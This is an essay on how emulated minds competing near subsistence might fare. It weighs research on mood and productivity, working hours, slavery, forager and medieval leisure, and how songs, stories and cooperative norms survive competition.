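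Selecting for behaviour can also mislead the breeder about what an animal feels. Muir and colleagues mention a nervous strain of hens that panicked when disturbed but whose heartbeat returned to normal sooner than a docile strain's. The docile birds may have been too frightened to move. They also consider breeding hens that don't dust-bathe, which would save space and energy in cages. These hens might still want to dust-bathe, and they would still have the parasites that dust-bathing removes. An employer who selected emulated minds for never complaining could be misled about their feelings in the same way.

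### Selection by an outside chooser

The philosopher Maarten Boudry and his colleague Simon Friederich distinguish blind natural selection, which tends to produce selfish creatures, from selection by breeders, developers and users, who can favour friendly ones. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) argues that AI systems are still domesticated, as dogs are, because people decide which ones to develop and release. He accepts that systems competing without such control could become dangerous.

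People completely controlled the breeding of commercial hens, yet the hens still became more deadly to one another. An outside chooser protects only the traits they want and can observe. Dogs became friendly because their owners lived with them and cared how they behaved, whereas a client who buys legal work from an emulated mind might see only the contract it drafts.

Boudry's test for domestication is control over reproduction. By that test, emulated minds would be domesticated if firms or clients decided which to copy, and feral, like a cat that finds its own mates, if they owned their hardware and paid for their own copies. Many would probably be in between, since a clan's numbers would depend both on demand for its work and on its own wish to multiply. Selection by clients would favour good work, while selection among clans that controlled their own copying would also favour the wish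 to make more copies, whether or not clients wanted them.

Unlike chickens, emulated minds could also say that a working arrangement was hurting them, demand rest as a condition of being copied, or read the evidence on hens and refuse to be judged by individual output. They could pay to archive copies of themselves from before selection, much as the Alberta researchers still keep the 1957 strain of chickens.

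But selection would also act against willingness to object, because a firm could copy an equally able clan that made no such demands. Refusal would work best for clans whose skills were hard to replace, or where the same terms applied to every worker a firm could hire.

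## Whether happy and engaged workers produce more

In a passage of *Superintelligence* headed *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, Bostrom asks how an emulated worker would feel in an economy that maximized output. He warns readers not to answer by imagining themselves working without end and never seeing their families. An employer could adjust an emulated worker's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, and an owner who wanted the highest return would choose whichever mood made the worker most productive. Whether the work was fun would depend on which mood was most productive in each job.

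Bostrom thought nobody knows whether happy workers produce more. If joyful eagerness works best, emulated minds might live in high spirits in cheap virtual palaces, free of illness. But cheerful people may waste energy on fanciful ideas, and a sullen or anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes may be more productive in most jobs.

Surveys around the world find that most people call themselves quite happy or very happy. Bostrom gives this finding little weight, because a level of happiness that helped hunter-gatherers need not help modified emulations. Cheerfulness may have spread because it showed others that a person was healthy and well liked. If so, human brains would be happier than efficiency requires, and an employer who could modify them might make them less cheerful.

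Evidence about today's workers can help a firm decide which people to copy and what mood to run each copy in. Surveys that compare workers help with the first decision because they can show whether happy people tend to be productive, whatever the reason. For the second, the firm needs to know whether the same person does more when happier, which experiments on mood can test.

### Cheering people up before they work

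Oswald, Proto and Sgroi (2015), in *Happiness and Productivity*, tested whether raising people's mood makes them more productive. Participants added up numbers against the clock and earned money for each correct answer. Before the task, the experimenters cheered up a random selection of them, for example with a comedy film or with free chocolate and fruit. Across three experiments, those participants were about 12% more productive. They attempted more sums but were no more accurate, so the gain seems to have come from effort.

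In a fourth experiment, people who had recently suffered a bereavement or a serious illness in the family were less happy and got less done. This evidence is weaker because bereavement can also harm work for reasons other than unhappiness, such as lost sleep.

The participants worked for minutes, and the lift from a comedy film probably fades long before the end of a working day, which limits how far the result applies to offices. This limit matters less for Hanson's short-lived spurs, because a firm could save a copy of a worker on a very good morning and start every spur from that file.

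### Gloomy weather and telephone sales

Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2022), in *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, studied 1,793 people who sold phone, broadband and television contracts at 11 British Telecom call centres. Every Thursday for six months, the workers received an email asking how happy they had felt that week, and replied by clicking one of five faces. The final analysis covers 12,282 weekly answers from 1,157 people, and the most common answer was the saddest face.

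When Bellet and colleagues simply compared each worker's happier and unhappier weeks, sales were only 1.4% higher for each extra point of happiness on a scale from 0 to 10. They think this figure is too low because errors in survey answers weaken the measured link, and because busy weeks raise sales while making workers less happy. In an earlier version of the paper, Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2020), workers' reported mood was about a fifth of a standard deviation lower in weeks when they took twice as many calls.

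The researchers therefore looked for something that changed mood and had no other effect on sales. They chose gloomy weather near each call centre. Calls from all over the country went to any free operator who handled that type of enquiry, so fog in Swansea made no difference to the customers its staff served. The buildings ranged from glass towers to warehouses with almost no windows. Gloomy weather lowered mood only where staff could see it, which suggests that the view was responsible rather than wet roads or illness.

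When the gloom visible to staff rose by one standard deviation, their happiness fell by 0.195 points and their sales fell by about 2.6%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the estimate of about 13% more sales per extra point of happiness, or roughly three more sales in a week with 25. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 extra sales to 6. The 2020 version used the weather alone, without the windows, and found a gain of about 24.5% for each step on the five-face scale, or about 10% per point on the longer scale.

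Happier workers took slightly more calls (5.3 an hour instead of 5), but nearly all the extra sales came from turning more calls into purchases. Mood made almost no difference to routine orders and the most difference when a worker had to renegotiate a contract with an existing customer, especially in weeks when customers across the country were dissatisfied. Happier staff didn't take shorter breaks or work more overtime, though the firm gave them little freedom to do either. Their customers were no more satisfied, so some of the extra sales may have been contracts that the customers would have been better off without.

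The figure of 13% is probably too high for ordinary changes in mood. The weather typically moved mood by a fifth of a point, and the estimate extrapolates from this to a whole point. One standard deviation in a worker's weekly mood is about 2.4 points, which at the same rate would change sales by about a third. Mood would then account for around two-fifths of the variation in each worker's sales, which is hard to believe when the hours they spent selling also varied a lot. Survey errors exaggerate how much mood varies, so the implied share is somewhat smaller, but still large. The design also relies on differences in window coverage among only 11 buildings.

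### Happier workers who took fewer calls

*Effect of mood and worker incentives on workplace productivity* (Coviello, Deserranno and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite at nine call centres owned by an American retailer. The researchers had records for 2,720 workers, most of whom handled questions, complaints and returns instead of selling. Workers could report their mood on the firm's staff website by choosing one of five answers, from "frustrated" to "unstoppable". The researchers used two influences on mood that were unrelated to the callers: rain near the call centre, and whether a local professional sports team had won or lost the day before.

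A one-point improvement on this five-point scale reduced the calls a worker answered by 0.9 to 1.3 an hour, from an average of 7.1, a fall of 13–19%. Calls lasted as long as before and customers were equally satisfied. Happier workers answered fewer calls because they spent more time off the phone and unavailable, adding 3 to 5 percentage points to a normal downtime of about 9%.

The two studies' results may differ partly because they counted different things. Taking fewer calls isn't necessarily a failure, because British Telecom workers who rushed through calls sold less. But happier staff there took more calls, so the results conflict even on the number of calls.

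How workers were paid probably explains more. Over 80% of the American observations come from workers on fixed pay, and good moods reduced output most among them. The effect was weaker among workers who earned some commission and positive among those who earned most of their pay that way. About 70% of the British workers received a large performance bonus. Coviello and colleagues warn that high commission is partly a result of good work, so comparing pay schemes doesn't isolate their effect. They also note that jobs with incentive pay account for less than 20% of hours worked in the United States, so the British result may be less typical.

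The American estimates extrapolate even further from the data than the British ones. Rain lowered mood by less than 0.04 points, so a full point is about 27 times the change that rain caused. Workers reported their mood on only 15% of the days they worked. Rain also had an effect in call centres without windows, which is hard to reconcile with the British finding that staff have to see the weather. When the analysis did not use rain or sport to isolate the effect of mood, a one-point better mood was associated with only 1% fewer calls.

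Smaller studies are inconclusive. CBS News reports that in a study of 29 call-centre workers by Steffanie Wilk and a colleague, those who started the day in a bad mood did less work than cheerful colleagues, and did it less well. But Coviello and colleagues report that the same study found no statistically significant link between mood and calls per hour.

An emulated mind that had to earn enough to pay for its own hardware would have the strongest kind of performance pay, so the British study is probably the better guide to how it would behave. A mind that an employer owned and did not pay would have less reason to produce more when it was happy. But the employer could see every idle second, so it could easily prevent the extra downtime that Coviello and colleagues found.

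### Work that seems to matter

In *Man's Search for Meaning* (2008), Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec tested whether people work harder when their work leads to something. They paid 40 students to assemble Lego figures, starting at $2 for the first and paying 11 cents less for each one after it. Half the students saw their finished figures line up on the desk. For the others, the experimenter took each figure apart while they built the next. The first group built 10.6 figures on average and the second built 7.2, although the task and pay rates were the same. Students who liked Lego built more than the rest in the first group, but liking Lego made little difference in the second.

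Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner (2013) ran a larger test in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*. They hired about 2,500 online workers to label medical images. They told some that the labels would help cancer researchers, told others nothing about the purpose, and told a third group that the labels would be discarded. Workers who heard about the cancer research were more likely to accept the job and labelled more images than those told nothing, with no clear change in quality. Workers who expected their labels to be discarded labelled as many images as those told nothing, but less carefully.

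In both experiments people could stop whenever they liked, so the main result was how long they were willing to continue. That willingness matters to an employer of people, who are scarce and can leave, but it would matter much less to a firm that could replace a bored worker with a fresh copy. The drop in quality among workers who thought their labels were useless is more relevant to emulated minds, because copying doesn't fix careless work. But the sense of purpose in these experiments depended on what the experimenters told or showed people, and an employer who controlled everything a copy could see might create that sense even if the work had no purpose.

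### Satisfied people and engaged teams

*The Job Satisfaction–Job Performance Relationship* (2001), by Timothy Judge and colleagues, is the standard source on whether satisfied workers perform better, which is relevant to choosing whom to scan. It combines 312 samples covering more than 54,000 workers. The average correlation between satisfaction and performance was about 0.18 as measured and 0.30 after correction for measurement error in both. It was about 0.5 in the most complex jobs. A correlation of 0.3 means that differences in satisfaction account for about 9% of the differences in performance.

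Much of this evidence relies on supervisors' ratings. Bellet and colleagues point out that a supervisor may rate a cheerful, agreeable employee higher even if that employee produces no more than others, which would inflate the correlation.

The polling company Gallup reports larger differences between teams. Its 2024 meta-analysis of employee engagement, meaning workers' involvement in and enthusiasm for their jobs, covers more than 180,000 business units. Those in the top quarter for engagement were 18% more productive than those in the bottom quarter when measured by sales, and 14% more productive when measured by production records. These gaps are larger than the difference between typical teams, and success may make workers more enthusiastic. Gallup also sells engagement surveys, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

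Share prices provide evidence that doesn't depend on supervisors. Bellet and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Alex Edmans, which found that firms on a list of the hundred best American companies to work for earned higher long-run stock returns than their industries. But firms differ in many ways besides how their workers feel, and those differences could explain the higher returns.

### Hours and rest

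Bostrom's scenario of non-stop drudgery assumes that longer hours bring more output. In *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2015), John Pencavel tested this with records of British munitions workers, mostly women, from the First World War. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week and more slowly after that. People who worked 70 hours produced little more than people who worked 56. The factories set hours to meet wartime demand, not at random, and the work was physical, so the threshold may be different in an office.

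In *"Give me a break!"*, Patricia Albulescu and colleagues (2022) combined 22 studies of breaks of up to ten minutes. Breaks made people more energetic and less tired by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect on performance was about half as large and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is weaker evidence for breaks than Hanson's argument suggests, though many of the tasks were shorter than a working day.

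The largest recent study of a shorter working week measured well-being, not output. *Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being* (Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries for six months. The organisations cut working hours without cutting pay. Burnout fell, and job satisfaction and health improved, while workers at 12 comparison companies showed no such change. The employees also rated their own ability to work more highly.

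An organisation that moves from five days to four must produce 25% more per day to match its previous output, and self-ratings can't show whether it does. The organisations in the trials had volunteered, and many had reorganised their work first, for example by cutting meetings. If a firm can save a day by holding fewer meetings, a rival could do the same and still work five days.

All this evidence comes from workers whose bodies and brains need time to recover. An emulated worker that started every morning from the same rested file would never reach the fiftieth hour of a working week. Pencavel's result would give firms a reason to protect the free time of long-lived minds that learn on the job, and perhaps of the original from which they make daily copies, but little reason to give the copies time off.

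### Labour under threat

Slavery is the clearest case of profitable work by people who were treated terribly. The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman compared farms in the American South and North in *Time on the Cross* (1974), using records from the 1860 census. They calculated that southern slave farms produced about 35% more than northern family farms from the same amounts of land, labour and capital. They attributed this mainly to large plantations where gangs worked intensely and steadily. They played down the importance of whipping, calculating an average of 0.7 whippings a year for each field hand from one Louisiana planter's diary.

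The historian Herbert Gutman replied that the same diary recorded a whipping every four or five days, often enough to keep everyone on the plantation afraid. Other critics, including Paul David, Peter Temin and Gavin Wright, argued that the 35% measured the value of crops in a year of exceptional demand for cotton, which northern farms couldn't grow. Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch later estimated that the formerly enslaved population worked about a third fewer hours after emancipation. Planters had therefore got much of their output by taking time that people, once free, chose to spend on their families and themselves. Few of the critics doubted that slavery made money for the planters.

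Part of that money came from paying enslaved people far less than free workers would have demanded. Coercion would save an employer of emulated minds very little on wages, because competition among willing copies would already have brought pay close to the cost of hardware. Coercion would be profitable only if threats also raised output per unit of hardware.

Threats may raise output in some jobs. Stefano Fenoaltea argued in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984) that fear can extract effort but spoils work that needs care. Slaveholders therefore drove field gangs with the whip but more often offered skilled craftsmen rewards, sometimes including the chance to buy their freedom. Similarly, in the British Telecom results, mood mattered for negotiation but hardly at all for routine orders. If Fenoaltea is right, competition would be most likely to produce frightened workers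 in simple jobs where a supervisor can easily count the output.

### How emulated workers would differ

The people in these studies are mostly ordinary workers, so the link could weaken or reverse among the exceptional people whom firms would copy. They can also quit, and those who hate a job most tend to do so. Researchers therefore rarely observe how much someone produces after years of being miserable in a job they can't leave.

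None of these experiments tested the anxiety that worried Bostrom. They compared cheerful people with people in an ordinary mood, and the weather made some workers a little gloomier. None kept workers anxious for months to see whether they made fewer mistakes, and no ethics committee would allow it. The results are therefore better evidence about whether joy helps than about whether dread would help more.

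A good mood may also raise output through something an employer could supply directly. If cheerful people do more sums because they have more energy, a simulated stimulant could provide the energy without the cheer. The workers who sold more in happier weeks might have done so because they sounded friendlier on the phone, and a firm might be able to produce a friendly voice at lower cost. The tweak for trust threatened friendship among team-mates in the same way.

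Cheap adjustment could also help workers. Bellet and colleagues cite a survey in which about 79% of American managers expected unhappiness to reduce productivity. Yet in countries such as Britain and the United States, work is among the activities during which people are least happy. One possible reason is that better buildings, kinder managers and shorter hours cost more than they return. Improving an emulated mind's mood could cost almost nothing, so even a 1% gain in output would be enough to make it profitable.

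Happy workers could still have poor lives. Bostrom notes that the outcome might be deeply objectionable on other grounds even if every worker were constantly pleased with its condition. Job satisfaction surveys measure whether people like their work, not whether they have friends outside it, chose it freely, or would still want it after seeing the alternatives. An emulated mind with an adjusted mood could give the highest score every week even if none of these were true of it.

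### A range for the link

The results are easier to compare as correlations. For the two call-centre studies, the correlation is the plain association between mood and output, estimated without using the weather or sport, multiplied by the standard deviation of mood and divided by the standard deviation of output.

| Comparison | Correlation with output |
|---|---|
| American retailer, same worker on different days | about −0.02 |
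| British Telecom, same worker in different weeks | about 0.07 |
| Job satisfaction across workers, as measured | about 0.18 |
| Job satisfaction across workers, corrected for error | about 0.30 |

A defensible range for the correlation among today's workers is 0 to 0.3. The lower end fits routine work and fixed pay, and the upper end fits complex work and performance pay. Supervisors' bias raises the satisfaction figures and measurement error lowers the uncorrected ones, so the most reasonable guess is 0.1 to 0.2. On the separate question of what happens when an employer makes the same person happier, the most careful studies that found a benefit suggest gains of around 10% from a noticeable lift in mood. The American study suggests that the effect could be zero or negative where workers don't gain from producing more.

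If happiness and productivity have a correlation of 0.15, then by the formula for correlated responses, an economy filled with copies of the single best worker would be about one standard deviation happier than people are now. This would hold only if firms chose among existing people and didn't alter their moods. If engineers could make a sullen version of that worker 2% more productive than the cheerful one, firms would have a reason to run the sullen version, however happy the original was when scanned.

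## Leisure and culture among foragers and farmers near subsistence

Most of the workers in those studies were rich by the standards of earlier centuries. Until about two hundred years ago, most people lived close to subsistence, and many had to defend their land against neighbours. If poverty and competition remove leisure and art, these people should have had little of either, and today's leisure would be a product of wealth, as Hanson's dreamtime argument holds. The evidence comes from foragers, who live by hunting, fishing and gathering wild food, and from farmers who grew little more than they ate.

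### How long foragers work

In 1966 the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called hunter-gatherers "the original affluent society". In an essay of that name, he argued that they wanted little and could get it with three to five hours of work a day. His best-known evidence came from Richard Lee, who followed a camp of !Kung in the Kalahari Desert of southern Africa for four weeks in 1964. Lee recorded when people left camp and returned, and found that adults spent about 2.4 days a week, or roughly 20 hours, hunting or gathering.

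Another anthropologist, David Kaplan, collected the objections in *The Darker Side of the “Original Affluent Society”* (2000). Lee's first count left out work done in camp. When he added toolmaking, cooking, butchery, and fetching water and firewood, the total rose to 44.5 hours a week for men and 40.1 for women. His four-week count also ended on 1 August, just before the leanest months of the year. Lee answered that people in industrial countries also do chores, which he put at about 40 hours a week on top of their jobs.

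Sahlins's other main source was weaker. Researchers in Arnhem Land, northern Australia, persuaded nine adults from a mission station to live on wild food for eleven days. The group had no children to feed, and on the fifth day several of the men walked to the nearest settlement to buy flour and rice.

Foragers could work short hours and still go hungry. The demographer Nancy Howell, who spent two years with the !Kung, saw a great deal of leisure in camp even at the worst time of year, but she also found people very thin and complaining of hunger in every season. *!Kung nutritional status and the original "affluent society"*, a re-analysis of data from the 1960s, found their nutrition and health precarious at best.

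Bhui, Chudek and Henrich (2019), in *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society*, had much better data. Between 1972 and 1987, anthropologists in eight small societies in Africa, Asia and South America recorded what randomly chosen people were doing at random times of day, making 45,019 observations of 863 adults. Bhui and colleagues counted housework, food preparation and childcare as work, and estimated how weekly hours changed with the share of work that people did for the market.

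| Hours of work a week | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| !Kung, hunting and gathering only (average for all adults) | about 20 | about 20 |
| !Kung, with toolmaking and housework | 44.5 | 40.1 |
| Eight small societies, no work for the market | 45–47 | 53 |
| Eight small societies, all work for the market | 57–60 | 50–53 |

Few people in the eight societies worked entirely for the market, so the last row is largely an extrapolation. In time diaries from 14 industrial countries, men in fully commercial work also worked 10 or 11 hours more, but there was no clear difference for women. The Efe of central Africa, the nearest to full-time foragers in the sample, worked the second least of all 22 populations. Bhui and colleagues could not establish what causes the longer hours.

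Foragers had much less free time than Sahlins claimed, but poverty did not fill their days with work.

### How farming spread although it made life harder

Comparisons between peoples mix the effect of farming with differences in climate and custom. *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time* (Dyble, Thorley and colleagues, 2019) avoided much of this problem by comparing ten camps of one people, the Agta of the northern Philippines. The share of work outside camp that was not foraging ranged from none in some camps to 80% in others, and most of it was labour in rice fields their neighbours owned. The researchers recorded everyone's activity four times a day.

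Adults spent an average of 35% of daylight on leisure, including rest and socialising. Women had less leisure in camps that did more work other than foraging. The researchers estimated that women in a camp where 80% of work was not foraging would have about 22 percentage points less leisure than women in a camp that only foraged, or about 2 hours 40 minutes less in a twelve-hour day. Men's leisure hardly differed. The sample was only ten camps, but the result held after the researchers allowed for age and the care of young children.

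Earlier work had found worse health and more child deaths in the more settled, agricultural Agta camps, but also more births. Abigail Page and colleagues reported in 2016 that the extra births outweighed the extra deaths, so settled mothers had more surviving children. Farming could spread this way without improving farmers' lives.

If farming women raised 2.4 children to adulthood and foraging women 2.1, a farming population that started at a thousandth of the foragers' numbers would catch up after about 52 generations, or roughly 1,300 years. This would happen even if every farmer had less leisure and worse health than any forager. The actual spread of farming took longer. People began farming in several parts of the world from around 12,500 years ago, and by 5,000 years ago it was the main way of getting food. Early farmers may have produced more food than foragers per hectare but not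 per hour.

Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it was not a mistake, because nobody chose it, and Stone Age people had no way to agree across whole continents to refuse it. Single groups could refuse, and Sahlins wrote that the Hadza of Tanzania had turned down farming to keep their leisure. But the foragers anthropologists could study mostly lived on land farmers had not wanted, such as desert or dense forest. Foragers on good soil lost their land long before anyone could record how much they worked, so the groups that were studied may not be typical.

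Today's foragers also gain from having farmers nearby. The Agta sell or trade about half of their meat and fish. Trading meat for rice gives them about 2.5 times as many calories, and trading fish for rice gives them about 3.5 times as many. Some of their leisure depends on trade that was not available to foragers before farming.

### Working days and holidays in England

European farmers had slack seasons and regular feasts. In the later Middle Ages, the church expected English people to stop work on Sundays and several dozen holy days. Parishes held processions, plays and drinking parties on these days to raise money for the church. In 1536, under Henry VIII, the church abolished most of the lesser feasts that fell during the harvest, partly because they kept people from bringing in the crops.

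Nobody recorded how many days a year ordinary labourers worked, so historians have to infer it. Hans-Joachim Voth used the testimony of witnesses in London trials, who often mentioned what they had been doing when a crime took place. According to Bhui and colleagues, he estimated that the working hours of men in London rose over the course of the Industrial Revolution from roughly 2,300 to 3,300 a year, or from 44 to 63 a week. Voth attributed much of the increase to the loss of holy days and of "Saint Monday", the custom of taking Monday off.

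Robert Allen and Jacob Weisdorf (2011) calculated how many days a man had to work in each period to buy a fixed basket of basic goods, and compared this with other estimates of how long people did work. They concluded that farm workers lengthened their working year on two occasions, both times because they had become poorer, not because they wanted to buy more. Townspeople increasingly worked more than they needed to buy the basket, which left money for new kinds of goods.

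Humphries and Weisdorf (2019) compared the pay of men hired by the year with the wages of men hired by the day. Dividing the yearly pay by the daily wage suggests how many days a labourer had to work to earn a year's income. They concluded that historians had overestimated the medieval working year and underestimated the industrial one.

Each method of estimating the working year has a doubtful step. Witnesses in London courts were not typical of the country, labourers did not buy the same basket of goods in every century, and a man hired by the year also gained security that a day labourer lacked. The historian John Hatcher doubted that anyone could ever measure the labour of seventeenth- and eighteenth-century England "with any pretence of accuracy". The estimates agree more on the direction of change than on the numbers, and in most the working year lengthens towards 1800.

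If that is right, poverty lengthened working hours more in England than in the Kalahari, probably because English labourers had more to gain from extra work. Once game was scarce, a !Kung hunter gained almost nothing by going out again, whereas an English labourer could earn wages for an extra day as long as someone would hire him. Emulated minds would be in the labourer's position, because a firm could sell another hour of their legal or programming work at almost any time. Hours in industrial countries have fallen over the last century, as people became rich enough to give up some of their pay.

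### Lords, masters and raiders

Farming societies also became more unequal, and many people lost control of their time. Unfree tenants in medieval England commonly owed their lord two or three days' work a week on his land, and more at harvest. Domesday Book, the survey of 1086, listed about one person in ten as a slave. The leisure of tenants and slaves depended on how much work a lord could force them to do, as well as on how much they needed to do to feed themselves.

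Kaplan argues that spare time alone doesn't produce elaborate culture, because a society also has to free some adults from getting food and give them a reason to specialise. In unequal farming societies, rents and taxes paid for this, so court musicians and cathedral masons practised their crafts while the people who fed them worked longer than foragers did. An economy of emulated minds could divide in the same way, with clans that owned hardware paying a few others to make music.

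Poor and coerced people kept a culture of their own unless their masters saw it as a threat. After the Stono rebellion of 1739, South Carolina banned enslaved people from using drums, which could carry signals, but they kept making rhythms by clapping and stamping. An employer who could inspect or edit a worker's mind could enforce such a ban much more thoroughly.

Foragers had few lords, but their lives were not peaceful. Lee counted 22 killings among the !Kung between 1920 and 1955. Early farmers killed one another too. At Talheim in Germany, archaeologists found the remains of 34 men, women and children whom attackers had killed about 7,000 years ago.

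Economic historians have pointed out that disease and violence can raise the living standards of survivors by keeping the population small. Kaplan cites a childhood death rate of about 50% among the !Kung. If women have 4.5 births on average and half the children die, each generation is only about 12% larger than the last, and in bad periods it shrinks. Such a population rarely grows so large that everyone has to work all day to eat, which leaves some time for leisure. Firms could copy emulated minds within days, and infection would not reduce their numbers, so nothing would stop the copies from multiplying until wages only just covered the cost of hardware.

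### Songs and stories

People made music even when they were poor. Samuel Mehr and colleagues searched a large database of ethnographies in 2019 and found reports of music in all 315 societies, according to *Singing and Social Identity in Young Children*. They also played songs from around the world to more than 29,000 listeners, who did better than chance at judging whether a song was for love, healing, dancing or soothing a baby. *Group singing is globally dominant and associated with social context* reports that groups performed about two-thirds of the songs in two worldwide collections.

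Particular kinds of music can still vanish. The Northern Aché of Paraguay, who foraged until the twentieth century, had no lullabies or group dancing during the decades the anthropologist Kim Hill studied them. Nautilus' *This Plaintive Song Is From a Land Without Lullabies* describes how the Aché sing alone, the men mostly about hunting and the women about loved ones who have gone. Hill and his colleague Manvir Singh think the Aché lost their social music when epidemics killed many of them and deforestation drove the rest onto a reservation. They also lost puberty ceremonies and hunting magic, according to ASU News' *New research suggests lullabies and dancing are not universal* (2025). In UC Davis' *Study Suggests Dance and Lullabies Aren’t Universal Human Behaviors*, Singh says that people may still have evolved adaptations for dancing, but that keeping dance alive depends more on teaching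 than he had suspected.

The Aché lost their dances because the people who knew them died or stopped passing them on, not because non-dancers outcompeted dancers. Exact copying would protect emulated minds from this kind of loss, since every copy would know what its original knew. But a tradition that none of the scanned people knew would be missing from the start.

Polly Wiessner's research on the !Kung shows when poor people find time for stories. In *Embers of society* (2014) she compared talk by day with talk around the fire at night, mainly from notes she had taken on 174 conversations in 1974. Each conversation involved at least five people. The University of Utah's account of the study, *Firelight talk of the Kalahari Bushmen* (2014), gives the shares:

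| Topic | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints, criticism and gossip | 34% | 7% |
| Economic matters, such as hunting | 31% | 4% |
| Jokes | 16% | not given |
| Stories | 6% | 81% |

The stories were about past hunts, marriages, murders, affairs and truck breakdowns. Many spread news about distant people and reinforced institutions that members of a small camp seldom saw at work. One was xaro, an exchange system in which partners, some of them far away, promised each other food and shelter in hard times. According to the website Peaceful Societies, Wiessner also looked at records of 60 other forager societies and found the same shift towards the imaginary after dark. She called her study exploratory, and two !Kung camps can't represent all foragers.

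The strongest evidence that stories helped the people who told them comes from the Agta. *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling* (2017) reports that many Agta stories taught cooperation and equality between the sexes. People in camps with more good storytellers shared more in an experimental game. Agta also preferred to live with good storytellers, who had more children than others. If storytelling caused these advantages, it was adaptive for the storyteller as well as the camp. But it may not have been the cause, since a clever and generous person might tell good stories and attract help for other reasons.

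### Satisfaction at low incomes

Hanson expects descendants near subsistence to be "basically happy". *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of this among poor people today, a survey of 2,966 people at 19 rural sites around the world who rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Most of the sites had estimated incomes below $1,000 per person a year, yet the average rating was 6.8. Four sites averaged above 8, as high as the richest countries, and the lowest averaged 5.1.

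National surveys suggest that people this poor should be much less satisfied. At $1,000 a year, the trend across countries in the Gallup World Poll implies a score of about 3.8, while the trend across the 19 sites implies about 7.4. Part of this gap comes from the wording of the questions. Gallup asks people to place their life on an imaginary ladder, and in countries where pollsters have also asked about satisfaction, those scores are up to a point higher. That leaves a gap of more than two points.

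Within the 19 sites, household wealth still made some difference, but it accounted for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. A model that also included each person's village explained about 35%. Galbraith and colleagues suggest that trust, family, and contact with nature may explain the differences between villages, though they did not measure these.

*Happy just because* (2021) surveyed 474 adults in three Indigenous societies in Bolivia, Cameroon and Indonesia and found satisfaction only slightly above neutral. People mostly gave reasons when they were dissatisfied, and the most common reasons concerned health. *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* (2020) cites earlier studies in which Inuit, Maasai and Amish people reported high satisfaction, and the most traditional Maasai were more satisfied than other Maasai.

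These surveys partly support Hanson. A low income does not by itself make people miserable, and emulated minds would be free of the illnesses that people in the three Indigenous societies complained about. But villagers who hunt, fish and farm for themselves usually decide when to work, and evidence from the Agta and the Efe suggests that many have plenty of time for family and friends. Emulated minds would have low incomes but might not have that free time, and unless they did, the surveys would be weak evidence about their well-being.

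### Why leisure survived

Leisure lasted among poor people for at least three reasons: their bodies tired, the seasons and darkness stopped their work, and some of what they did with free time was useful. Only the third reason would clearly apply to minds without bodies or seasons.

Physical fatigue probably explains much of the leisure people have near subsistence. Bhui and colleagues estimate that men in subsistence societies used at least as much energy as anyone else, although they worked fewer hours. In an MIT Sloan article, Bhui suggests that the strain of heavy physical jobs may lead men to work less. Among the Agta, men and women had almost the same leisure, 34% and 36% of daylight, although they divided the other work very differently. Dyble and colleagues suggest that men in the farming camps may already have been near the least rest a person can manage with. Even Voth's London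 men worked 3,300 hours a year, only 38% of the total. An emulated mind has no muscles to tire, and a firm could restart it from a rested copy whenever its concentration flagged.

Heat, rain, darkness and failed crops also forced foragers to stop working. The G/wi of the central Kalahari rest in the shade from about ten in the morning until four because working in the sun risks heatstroke. In 1974 high winds destroyed most of the nut crop in one !Kung area. By August people there had stopped looking for food, saying that nothing was worth hunting or gathering, and spent their time chatting and mending tools. Kaplan asks whether such "enforced idleness" should count as leisure.

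Foragers had to live through their idle weeks, and they spent them eating, talking and telling stories. A firm without orders could pause its emulated workers and pay only for storage. The nearest equivalent to a slack season would be a few hours when nobody wanted some of the hardware, which a clan might then use cheaply for its own pleasure. But the hardware's owners would have every reason to rent those hours to someone else.

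Useful culture has a better chance of surviving competition, but the forager evidence shows only that stories and songs had some benefit, not that the benefit justified giving up working time. In her abstract for CARTA's *Imagining Society*, Wiessner estimates that fire added four to six hours to the day and notes that these hours were not economically productive. If three hours of stories each night made a band 3% better at getting food, the band would lose no hunting time for that gain, because nobody could hunt in the dark. Emulated workers who could work for 15 hours but spent three of them on stories would need to produce 25% more in each of the other twelve to break even. Wiessner asks what happens to social life when artificial light turns firelit hours into working hours, and says that her research does not answer the question.

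Competition would therefore be hardest on forms of culture that take time away from work. Songs that set the pace for rowing or threshing took no time from the work, and emulated minds could keep such music as long as it didn't distract them. Copying could also reduce the time spent on stories per mind, as it did for the daily holiday in Alexander's example. If a firm made a thousand copies of a team that had just spent three hours by a simulated fire, the evening would take up only about eleven seconds per copied team. Many workers in such an economy would then remember evenings by the fire, though few such evenings would take place.

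## Competition between groups as a source of cooperation

In Agta camps with more good storytellers, people shared more, and everyone gained, including those who shared little themselves. Competition between individuals can't easily explain this sharing, because people who don't share still benefit. Competition between camps could explain it, because generosity can spread if generous camps outlast or outgrow stingy ones, even though a generous person does worse than a stingy neighbour. When the groups differ in learned norms, anthropologists call this cultural group selection. In this process, a norm spreads because groups that hold it outlast other groups, absorb them or attract imitators.

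### How a costly norm can spread

Suppose two groups have 100 members each. A member who shares gives up 0.1 successors and adds 0.5 successors to the group, spread evenly over everyone in it. In the generous group 80 members share, and in the stingy group 20 do.

| | Generous group | Stingy group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharers at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 50% |
| Successors per sharer | 1.3 | 1.0 | |
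| Successors per non-sharer | 1.4 | 1.1 | |
| Sharers after one round | 104 of 132 (78.8%) | 20 of 108 (18.5%) | 51.7% |

The fraction of sharers falls within both groups but rises in the whole population, because the group with most of the sharers grows faster. By the Price equation, selection between the groups raises the overall fraction by 3.0 percentage points and selection within them lowers it by 1.3.

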